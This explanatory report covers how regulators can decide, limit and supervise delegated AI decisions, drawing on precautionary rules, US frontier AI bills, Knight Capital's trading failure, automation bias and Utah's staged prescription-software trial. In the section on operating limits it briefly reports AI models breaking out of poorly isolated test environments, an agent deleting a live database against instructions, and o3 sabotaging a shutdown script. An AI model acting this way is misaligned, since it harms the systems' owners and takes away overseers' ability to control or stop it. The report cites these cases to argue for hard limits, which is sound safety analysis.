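Permission to delegate can be hard to reverse even when each mistake is easy to correct. Henry called a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the choices available later. A benefits agency can repay one claimant in a week, but if it has dismissed its experienced officials, it may need years to return to human decisions.

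The calculation also assumes that the study will settle the matter. Recall the poor safety test that 95% of safe models pass, but so do 80% of dangerous ones. If the year of waiting bought only that test, waiting would be worth

0.85 × 0.95 × 90 − 0.15 × 0.80 × 400 ≈ 24.7

That is slightly less than permitting the software at once. Before ordering a delay, a regulator should therefore ask what the study could find and how often it would miss a real flaw. A small trial may give better information than a year of waiting, though it exposes some people to the risk.

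### Without a probability

The figure of 85% was an assumption. For a new system, the regulator may have no sound basis for any figure, but can still work out how confident someone would need to be to permit the system now. If p is the chance that the system is safe, d is the benefit lost through delay and L is the loss from a flaw, permitting now beats waiting for a conclusive study when

p × d > (1 − p) × L

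The odds of safety, p ÷ (1 − p), must therefore be better than L ÷ d. For the prescription software, that is 400 ÷ 10, or 40 to 1, a probability of about 97.6%. For the payment agent, it is 40 ÷ 10, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance of safety range from 70% to 95%. Every expert should favour waiting on the prescription software, so the regulator doesn't need to find out who is right. But their estimates fall on both sides of 80%, so they would disagree about the payment agent, and more evidence would be worth having.

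| Rule | Prescription software (a flaw costs 400) | Payment agent (a flaw costs 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost and benefit | Wait, unless the chance of safety is above about 97.6% | Wait, unless the chance of safety is above 80% |
| Maximin | Wait, or refuse if the study has a cost of its own | The same |
| Minimax regret | Wait | Wait |
| Weak precaution | The regulator may restrict it without proof of a flaw | The same, but only if a loss of 40 counts as serious |
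| Strong precaution | Ban it until the developer shows that it is safe | The same, but only if a loss of 40 counts as serious |

The rules lead to more similar conclusions than their supporters' arguments suggest. For the prescription software, waiting is at least reasonable under all of them, because the study is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. The conclusions differ more for the payment agent, where a strict follower of maximin would delay a useful service to avoid a loss the bank could mostly reimburse.

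All these calculations need a list of possible outcomes. Under ignorance, the true loss might be 4,000 instead of 400, and the regulator would not know to include it. The regulator can then fall back on Stirling's advice to prefer reversible choices. Budish notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also gave weight to reversibility. The Commission would consider how far the results of a use could be reversed when deciding whether to add that use to the high-risk list.

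### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A principle that forbids any course of action until someone proves it safe also forbids doing nothing, because doing nothing carries risks too. If the health service refuses the prescription software, some patients will run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor. Nobody can prove that refusal is safe, so the principle rules out both permission and refusal. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice the dangers of the new thing and overlook those of carrying on as before.

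One reply is to limit when the principle applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest choice guarantees, and face outcomes they could not accept. This avoids the paralysis but leaves out many delegated decisions. A health service with long queues cares a lot about the possible gains from the prescription software, so Gardiner's conditions would not justify refusing it.

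Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must itself meet the standard that led the regulator to adopt it. The principle therefore cannot justify refusal if the evidence that refusal will seriously harm patients is as good as the evidence that permission will. This removes the contradiction, but it also obliges the regulator to compare the harms on both sides, which is most of what Sunstein asked for.

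Defenders can also point out that old dangers are better understood than new ones. Doctors make prescribing mistakes at roughly known rates, and one doctor's mistake does not spread to every surgery. A flaw in national software could affect every patient on the same drug in a single night. Treating the two risks differently then reflects what we know about them, not just prejudice against new things. But a regulator has to show this difference in each case, and the argument is much weaker for a fraud filter with ten years of records.

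Sunstein's objection refutes strong precaution as a general rule for new technology, but it is weaker against a narrower rule for catastrophes. Sunstein himself would let regulators give special weight to catastrophic outcomes whose odds nobody can estimate, provided they also count the costs of the precautions.

### The burden of proof

In practice, choosing a rule often means choosing who has to prove what. A government can allow a system until someone shows it is dangerous, as most countries do with ordinary consumer goods, or ban it until the developer shows it is safe, as they do with new medicines.

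The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the law allows a benefits system one harmful mistake per 100,000 decisions, and the only evidence is a record of 100,000 decisions. Even a perfect record would show only that the rate is probably below three per 100,000, so the developer could not prove that the system meets the limit. The regulator would need at least four mistakes to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the system exceeds the limit. Even if the true rate were three times the limit, the chance of seeing that many would be only about 35%. Usually neither side could prove its case, so the side with the burden would lose.

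There is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, who built the system and hold most of the evidence about it. If a system is allowed until someone shows that it is dangerous, its developer can gain by not looking for faults. A developer that has to show its system is safe needs good evidence to reach the market, though it will also be tempted to select which evidence to present. Some safe systems may fail to qualify, since even one well within the risk limit can easily make a mistake during a long test. A heavy burden also favours large companies, which can afford long tests.

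"Safe" must also mean safe to a stated standard, because no developer can show that nothing will go wrong. A developer can meet a requirement to show, for example, fewer than one harmful mistake in 100,000 decisions.

### Three bills before Congress

In December 2026 members of the US Congress were considering three bills on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on what happens before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

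The FRONTIER Act comes closest to allowing a model until someone shows that it is dangerous. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) reports that the original version, introduced on 23 July, had sponsors from both parties. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that the largest developers would hire a licensed outside organisation to judge every six months whether their safety practices were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, and King warns that more efficient training could produce equally capable models below it. Those models would be exempt from the bill's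 requirements even if no one had shown them to be safe.

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would ban the release of each advanced model until the government approved it. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, which would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the checks.

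The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, so part of the burden would fall on the developer. The Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One of the Act's sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once, but most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would mostly have to act after spotting a danger.

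| Bill | Default before release | Who checks the model or developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Allowed, unless the government blocks a dangerous model | Independent organisations | The July version went to two House committees; Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR | Banned until the government approves it | Independent organisations | Schiff announced it in the Senate on 3 December |
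| SAFE AI | Allowed if it meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Government evaluators | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The odds formula supports a heavier burden on frontier models. If a flaw could cause a loss of 10,000 and a delay causes a loss of 10, the odds of safety must exceed 1,000 to 1 before permitting now is better than waiting for a conclusive study. Campaigners have asked for much of what the stricter bills contain. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for mandatory government standards and more examination of models before deployment.

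The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, points out that an approval requirement is effective only to the extent that the government's testing centre has the staff and tools to examine every release. An overloaded office would either delay safe models or approve models without examining them properly. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

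The bills are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This helps the sponsors, who are mostly Democrats, but Democrats will still lack the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto. California may act first. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report for the state's governor that recommends a power to issue emergency shutdown orders. The incoming governor has promised to work on the report's recommendations from January.

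All three bills regulate models and their developers, so even a strict federal law would cover only part of the problem. An approved model could still be a bad choice for deciding benefits claims, and an agency that wanted to use it for that purpose would need a separate judgement about whether it should.

### When delay costs lives

People can die because a regulator waits. In *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that regulators should scrutinize conventional driving as closely as automated driving, so that they don't assume the status quo is safe.

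Driverless taxis are the best example of a case for moving quickly. According to the rates Waymo publishes, human drivers have about 20 more crashes involving serious injury or death per 100 million miles than its cars do. If those rates held in a new city, and the taxis replaced 100 million miles of human driving each year, a year's delay would result in about 20 more such crashes. The case is strong because the company has a long record, the harm from delay is measurable, and another year of study may add little to existing knowledge. It is weaker in a city with heavy snow, where the record provides almost no evidence of how the cars would perform and local tests could still change the decision.

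The loss from delay also has to be large compared with the harm that delay might prevent. In the prescription example, waiting for a conclusive study is worthwhile unless it loses more than about 71 of the benefit of 100. The loss could be that large if there is a severe shortage of doctors, but it almost certainly isn't if patients have to wait only a day or two.

The argument against delay is often weaker than it looks because there are other ways to help the people who are waiting. Slow benefits decisions leave claimants without food or rent, but the agency could hire more officials or make provisional payments. The harm from delaying the software is the difference between what it would achieve and what the best of these alternatives would. Supporters of autonomous weapons may be right that soldiers and civilians die while diplomats talk, but without realistic tests they cannot estimate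 how many lives the weapons would save.

Officials have their own reasons to wait too long. If a newly approved system kills someone, the victim is identifiable and the family knows whom to blame, but the people an earlier approval would have saved usually can't be identified. A regulator can correct for this by publishing its estimates of the harm from waiting and the harm from permitting side by side. The order to wait should also state what the study must find out and when the regulator will decide, because a second year of waiting does as much harm as the first and may produce no new information.

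## Limiting and supervising what the system can do

Once a regulator has permitted a delegation, operating limits can cap the harm it does even if nobody can predict how the system will fail. For example, a daily limit on a cash card can prevent a thief who has the card and its PIN from taking more than £300 a day, even if the bank knows nothing about the thief.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for an agent that handles money. If it can make at most n transactions an hour, each worth at most v, and staff will stop it within h hours, the most it can lose is

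n × v × h

If an agent can make 100 transactions an hour, each worth at most £50, and stopping it takes two hours, it can lose at most £10,000. The formula contains no probabilities, so this limit holds even for failures that nobody has imagined. But it covers only money. For example, an agent could lose £50 and also send a customer's medical records to a stranger.

### What each limit stops and misses

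Limits on where and in what conditions a system may operate keep it out of situations it has never encountered. A driverless taxi might be allowed to drive only on certain streets and in dry weather. Conditions can still change inside the boundary, so a car caught in sudden fog has to detect that it is outside its limits and find somewhere safe to stop. The ICRC has recommended limits on how long autonomous weapons operate and over what area, but civilians can walk into the area after launch. Software can be confined to an isolated computing environment, but this protects outsiders only if it is set up correctly. Claude models broke into real systems from test environments that were not properly isolated.

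Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can use. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs. It also advises firms to enforce that limit in the surrounding software, because an agent might not follow a written instruction not to use a tool. Replit's assistant deleted a live database despite having such an instruction.

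An agent can also misuse the powers it has. For example, one that can only renew prescriptions can still renew the wrong drug. Permissions are hardest to restrict when an agent operates a computer through its screen and keyboard because, as IMDA points out, it can then do anything a person could do with a browser.

Limits on size prevent a single enormous mistake, and limits on speed give people time to notice a run of smaller ones. The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total payment, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The agent could still pay one employee too much and another too little without exceeding the ceiling. A speed limit also does not stop slow errors, so a benefits system could wrongly refuse three people a day for years.

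IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. The automation company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

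Engineers can make some acts reversible by adding a delay, such as keeping deleted records for 30 days. But people can easily overestimate how reversible an act is. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but a thief who obtained one could copy files before anyone changed the password back. A benefits agency can later pay a claimant it wrongly refused, but it can't undo an eviction in the meantime.

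An automatic halt stops the system when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a shutdown power lets a person stop it for any reason. Both act only after something has started to go wrong, and an automatic halt misses harm that nobody measures. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a driverless taxi halts on a level crossing, so designers have to work out a safe way to stop.

The agent must also be unable to interfere with its off switch. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

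### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Financial markets have the longest experience of limiting fast, automated decisions, and much of it came from expensive failures. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its order penalising the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

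Knight's order-routing system ran on eight servers. A technician copied new code to seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on, so the eighth server ran the old function when customers' orders arrived with that setting.

The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. Without the counter, the server did not stop, and it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short in 74 others.

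The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing as the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

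Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running the old function too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff searched for the cause while the trading continued.

A simple block would have limited the loss before anyone understood the fault. Knight could have linked the $2 million limit to its orders or, as the SEC suggests, compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Neither check requires knowing about a missed server or an old function. People wrote every line of this software and still failed to foresee what it would do, so the case for such blocks is even stronger for agents whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed.

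### What trading rules require

American rules already required such a block. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset financial thresholds or appear to be duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss, but the firm's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A regulator that relies on certificates could ask firms to show that the block works by sending it a forbidden order.

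ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), written by the EU's markets regulator for national supervisors, sets out five controls that the EU requires on algorithmic orders before they reach the market. Firms must reject orders priced too far from the market, cap the value and volume of each order, limit how many messages they send, and stop a strategy that has repeated itself too many times. The limit on repetition is the most relevant to Knight's failure. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have let them through.

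In its briefing, ESMA says that hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, are mandatory, and it strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader. Traders must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. The briefing explains binding rules but is not itself binding.

An error at Citigroup shows the difference between the two kinds of block. On 2 May 2022 a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* quotes the regulator's finding that Citigroup had no hard block that would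 have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could override a pop-up alert.

European firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader sent each order, and must have a "kill functionality", the power to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a similar kill function, for use when, for example, their order book contains erroneous duplicates. A kill function cannot undo trades that have already gone through. At Knight it would have stopped the loss from growing, but the firm would still have had to sell whatever it had bought.

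Two of ESMA's expectations would suit other delegated decisions. Firms should be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and they should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. A benefits agency could write both into its contract for a claims system.

Circuit breakers halt trading across a whole market. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close normally pauses trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pauses give people time to find out whether there is real news behind the fall. Falls in the index triggered them four times in March 2020.

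Circuit breakers miss failures that don't move the whole market. Knight dominated trading in 37 shares whose prices moved by more than 10%, but it caused no general crash. A visible threshold can also change how people behave as the market approaches it. In January 2016, China introduced two circuit breakers, the second of which closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Traders hurried to sell before it took effect, the market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities suspended the scheme.

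### When many agents share a model

Limits on each firm may not be enough if agents at many firms act alike. Suppose 200 funds each use an agent that is allowed to sell up to $50 million of shares an hour. If all the agents rely on the same language model and it misreads a news report, they could sell $10 billion in an hour. No fund would have exceeded its limit, so a supervisor who inspected the funds one at a time would find nothing wrong.

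*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the danger to markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how agents are distributed, connected and governed. In Gong's account, markets become more fragile when agents resemble one another, when their analysis leads straight to trades, and when they depend on a few suppliers. The argument is theoretical, and Gong presents no case of AI agents causing a crash by moving together. Gong expects firms to supervise agents and keep them within narrow bounds in the near term.

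A precedent that did not involve language models occurred in August 2007, when many hedge funds that traded by similar mathematical rules lost heavily within a few days, apparently because some began selling and pushed down the prices of shares the others also held. Building many agents on one language model could make such similarity more common, though the agents can still differ in their instructions and data.

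Supervisors could measure the risk of agents failing together by asking firms which models their agents use and by comparing how agents from different firms respond to the same invented news. A market-wide limit has to account for many agents reaching their individual limits at once, and no single firm can set such a limit.

### Applying the limits to card payments

Most of these limits also apply directly to an agent that blocks suspicious card payments. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 card payments a minute and its agent normally blocks 20 of them.

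| Limit | Possible setting | What it stops | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Online purchases only | Customers stranded at a petrol station | A wrong block on an urgent train ticket |
| Permissions | The agent may hold a payment but not close an account | Lasting loss of the account | Unjustified holds |
| Speed | At most 60 blocks a minute | A faulty update that blocks everyone | A steady error affecting a few people a minute |
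| Reversibility | Blocks expire after an hour unless staff renew them | Customers locked out for days | A missed deadline for a payment |
| Automatic halt | After three minutes at the maximum, the bank's older filter takes over | A failure that lasts all night | Up to 180 wrong blocks before the switch |

If an update made the agent block every payment and staff took 45 minutes to stop it, as Knight's staff did, 450,000 payments would fail. With the speed limit and the automatic halt, at most 180 payments would fail.

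The speed limit also applies when the agent is right. If criminals tried 500 stolen cards a minute, the agent could block only 60 of them, and at least 440 fraudulent payments would go through each minute. The bank could instead send suspicious payments above the limit to a slower check, such as a text message asking the customer to confirm. Before setting any limit, a regulator needs to know what happens to the cases beyond it.

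### What governments ask for with AI agents

Singapore's government launched the first version of its framework in January 2026 and described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The current version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Besides limits on tools, autonomy and impact, IMDA asks organisations to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and to keep a central register of agents. As a rule, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A clerk, for example, could not use an agent to read files the clerk isn't allowed to open.

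The advice is practical, and its preference for hard limits over written instructions fits the lesson of Knight and Citigroup. But it sets no numerical limits, and the companies it features have an interest in making their own controls look good. It is also voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

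Other governments have mostly relied on existing rules or commissioned research. The Australian government paid for the study by Reid and colleagues, which identifies who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk list does not currently include AI-based trading, so most of the limits on it come from older trading rules, which require hard blocks for software that buys shares. The AI Act relies more on human supervision for the systems it classes as high-risk, including software that decides benefits claims.

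### Human supervision under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

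A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed both articles, along with other high-risk rules.

Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People who have been warned about a bias may still be unable to resist it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers catch, and it sets no maximum caseload. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button to an agency that then gives one official a thousand claims a day to review.

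### Why people miss a reliable machine's errors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that engineers automate routine work because people are unreliable, then leave people to deal with the rare failures, which are the hardest part. Researchers now call one version of this the "control problem". The better an imperfect machine performs, the less carefully people watch it, and the more likely they are to miss its remaining errors.

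Several causes combine to weaken human supervision. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also come to trust a machine that has been right many times. Supervisors may be unable to follow the machine's decisions at all, for example when it makes thousands of trades a second. Their skills also fade when they stop doing the work. These problems affect experts as well as beginners, and training helps only a little.

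Rarity alone makes errors harder to spot. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a benefits official checking a system's decisions showed the same pattern, the official would miss a larger share of its mistakes after it improved from 100 mistakes per 1,000 claims to 10.

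The better way to keep people alert is to give them real work, such as interviewing claimants, and leave the machine only the parts it does extremely well. A worse machine would also keep them alert, but few regulators would choose one. If the work can't be divided, an unsupervised machine with tight limits may be safer than one with a bored supervisor who everyone believes is watching.

### Evidence on human review

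Having a person work with a machine doesn't reliably lead to better decisions than the machine would make alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They tended to fall short of the better one when the task was to make a decision, and also when the AI was better than the person.

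A reviewer can add more errors than they remove, because most of the decisions they see are correct. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. The reviewer catches 12 of those errors but also overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20 new ones. The agency then makes about 28 errors instead of 20.

Training does not remove the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose. The doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. The group shown unchanged advice scored 85%, while the group shown advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. The study was small, but errors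 in half the cases should be easier to notice than a reliable system's rare errors.

The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. If an agency makes officials write a long justification each time they refuse to follow the machine, they may therefore refuse less often, even when refusal is justified. IMDA suggests requiring written justifications for both approving and rejecting high-risk actions, which avoids making approval the easier choice.

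Using an AI system for a long time can weaken the skills people need to review its decisions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

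Users of coding agents also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding tool let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, though the figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

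### Blaming the nearest human

A supervisor who cannot realistically prevent a failure may still get the blame for it. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces this pattern through the history of the autopilot. In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of its crew played cards and read books. As autopilots took over more of the flying, responsibility for accidents stayed with pilots. Elish later called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

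The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 fits this description closely. With the car's emergency braking disabled, Uber relied on a single safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the prospect of punishment may make other drivers pay attention. But federal investigators found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to counter the complacency that such work produces. Punishing the driver leaves those causes in place for the next driver. Elish and Hwang would also hold designers and engineers accountable, because those people decide what a human can see and do when the machine fails. Whatever the firm's share of legal responsibility, an investigator should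 ask whether an alert person in the same seat could have prevented the accident.

### When review works

Reviewers need enough time for each case. An official who reviews 1,000 benefits claims in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds per claim, which leaves little time to do more than read the machine's answer. If a proper check takes five minutes, the official can review 96 claims a day.

Officials also need information from sources other than the machine. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, because people stop reading long logs. But if the machine writes the request, it may leave out a fact that would have changed the decision. Officials should be able to open the claimant's own documents, and in difficult cases they could record a provisional view before they see the machine's.

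Reviewers have authority only if they can reject the system's decisions without being penalized. An official whose manager treats every override as a delay will soon learn to approve those decisions. Reviewers of a system that acts continuously also need the power to stop it, with clear instructions about when to do so, which Knight's engineers did not have.

Even when the system is busy, it should not send officials more cases than they can review. Ten officials who each review 12 claims an hour can handle 120 an hour. If the system has 500 to send in that time, it should have to wait, because otherwise the officials will fall behind or stop checking.

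An agency can measure whether its review works. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, but a low override rate could mean either careless reviewers or a very good system. The agency can tell which by planting errors. Airports already do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. If an agency adds 20 claims with known mistakes and its officials catch only six, they are probably missing most of the real mistakes as well.

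Nobody can review a card payment that must clear within a second, or a driverless taxi's decision to brake, in time to change it. For decisions like these, people are more useful setting limits beforehand, investigating automatic halts, and answering customers whose cards have stopped working.

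## Trying the system out and widening its authority in stages

When operating limits keep early mistakes small, a regulator can accept the risk of learning from real use. A developer can test a prescription agent on thousands of old cases, but these don't show whether patients will answer its questions honestly, or whether easy refills will lead them to stop seeing their doctor.

### Making room for experiments

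Legislators who don't yet know enough to write detailed national rules can let states try different ones. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court made the classic case for such experiments in 1932. By 2017, seven American states had passed their own laws on self-driving cars. Legislators can compare the results only if the states record the same things. If one state counts every minor collision and another counts only crashes that cause injuries, nobody can tell from their crash figures which law is better.

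Companies also choose where to try out their systems. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, picked the state partly for its "most mature AI sandbox", according to a founder quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some rules for a limited time, place or number of users.

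Rules can be specific to a technology without favouring one way of building it. For example, a rule for driverless taxis could require them to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at 60 metres, but let each company choose between cameras, radar and lasers. A company whose car fails the test can modify it and try again. But companies will design their cars around the test, and early on a regulator may not know enough to write a good one.

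Governments can also set aside places for testing. Since 2003 Japan has created special zones, called Tokku, where developers can test robots under relaxed rules. In Fukuoka they have tested walking robots on public roads. Sweden and Germany have allowed tests of self-driving cars in ordinary traffic. Such tests give insurers some of the accident figures they need to set premiums. However, the results may not apply elsewhere, since a robot that can walk on Fukuoka's pavements could still fall on icy ones.

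Two of Bryant Walker Smith's eight proposed strategies for regulating under uncertainty suit trials well. One is to delegate the safety case, leaving the developer to argue that its system is safe enough, so that rules develop alongside the technology. The other is to limit the duration of risk, which is meant to give reasonable design choices enough legal support. A design that is reasonable today may look crude in five years, so a regulator can accept it more easily if the permission expires.

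### A staged licence, step by step

Utah's trial combines several of these ideas. In January 2026 Doctronic, a New York start-up, began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents under a programme that lets the state temporarily waive specific rules. State officials describe the trial as the first American programme to give an AI system a legal role in such decisions (Medical Economics, 2026). *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

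A staged licence begins with entry conditions, such as those for Doctronic's prescription software. The software may renew about 190 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a database for more recent prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and refers complicated cases to a doctor. Patients must be told beforehand that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and they can ask for a doctor at any point.

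Entry conditions should also cover evidence. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. This is encouraging but only partly relevant, because urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is often a change that the patient hasn't noticed or doesn't mention.

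The next step is to set the number of cases at each level of review. The last column of the table uses the rule of three and assumes one renewal per patient.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | Highest plausible error rate if every reviewed case is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both stages |
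| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. The first 250 patients would also be spread across about 190 medicines. Most medicines would have only one or two cases, so a fault affecting a single drug could easily go unnoticed.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the design differently, with doctors reviewing the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. The state's list has at least nine groups, so that would mean 2,250 or more reviews before any renewal went out unchecked. Counting by group is much better, because software that handles allergy tablets well may still mishandle blood thinners.

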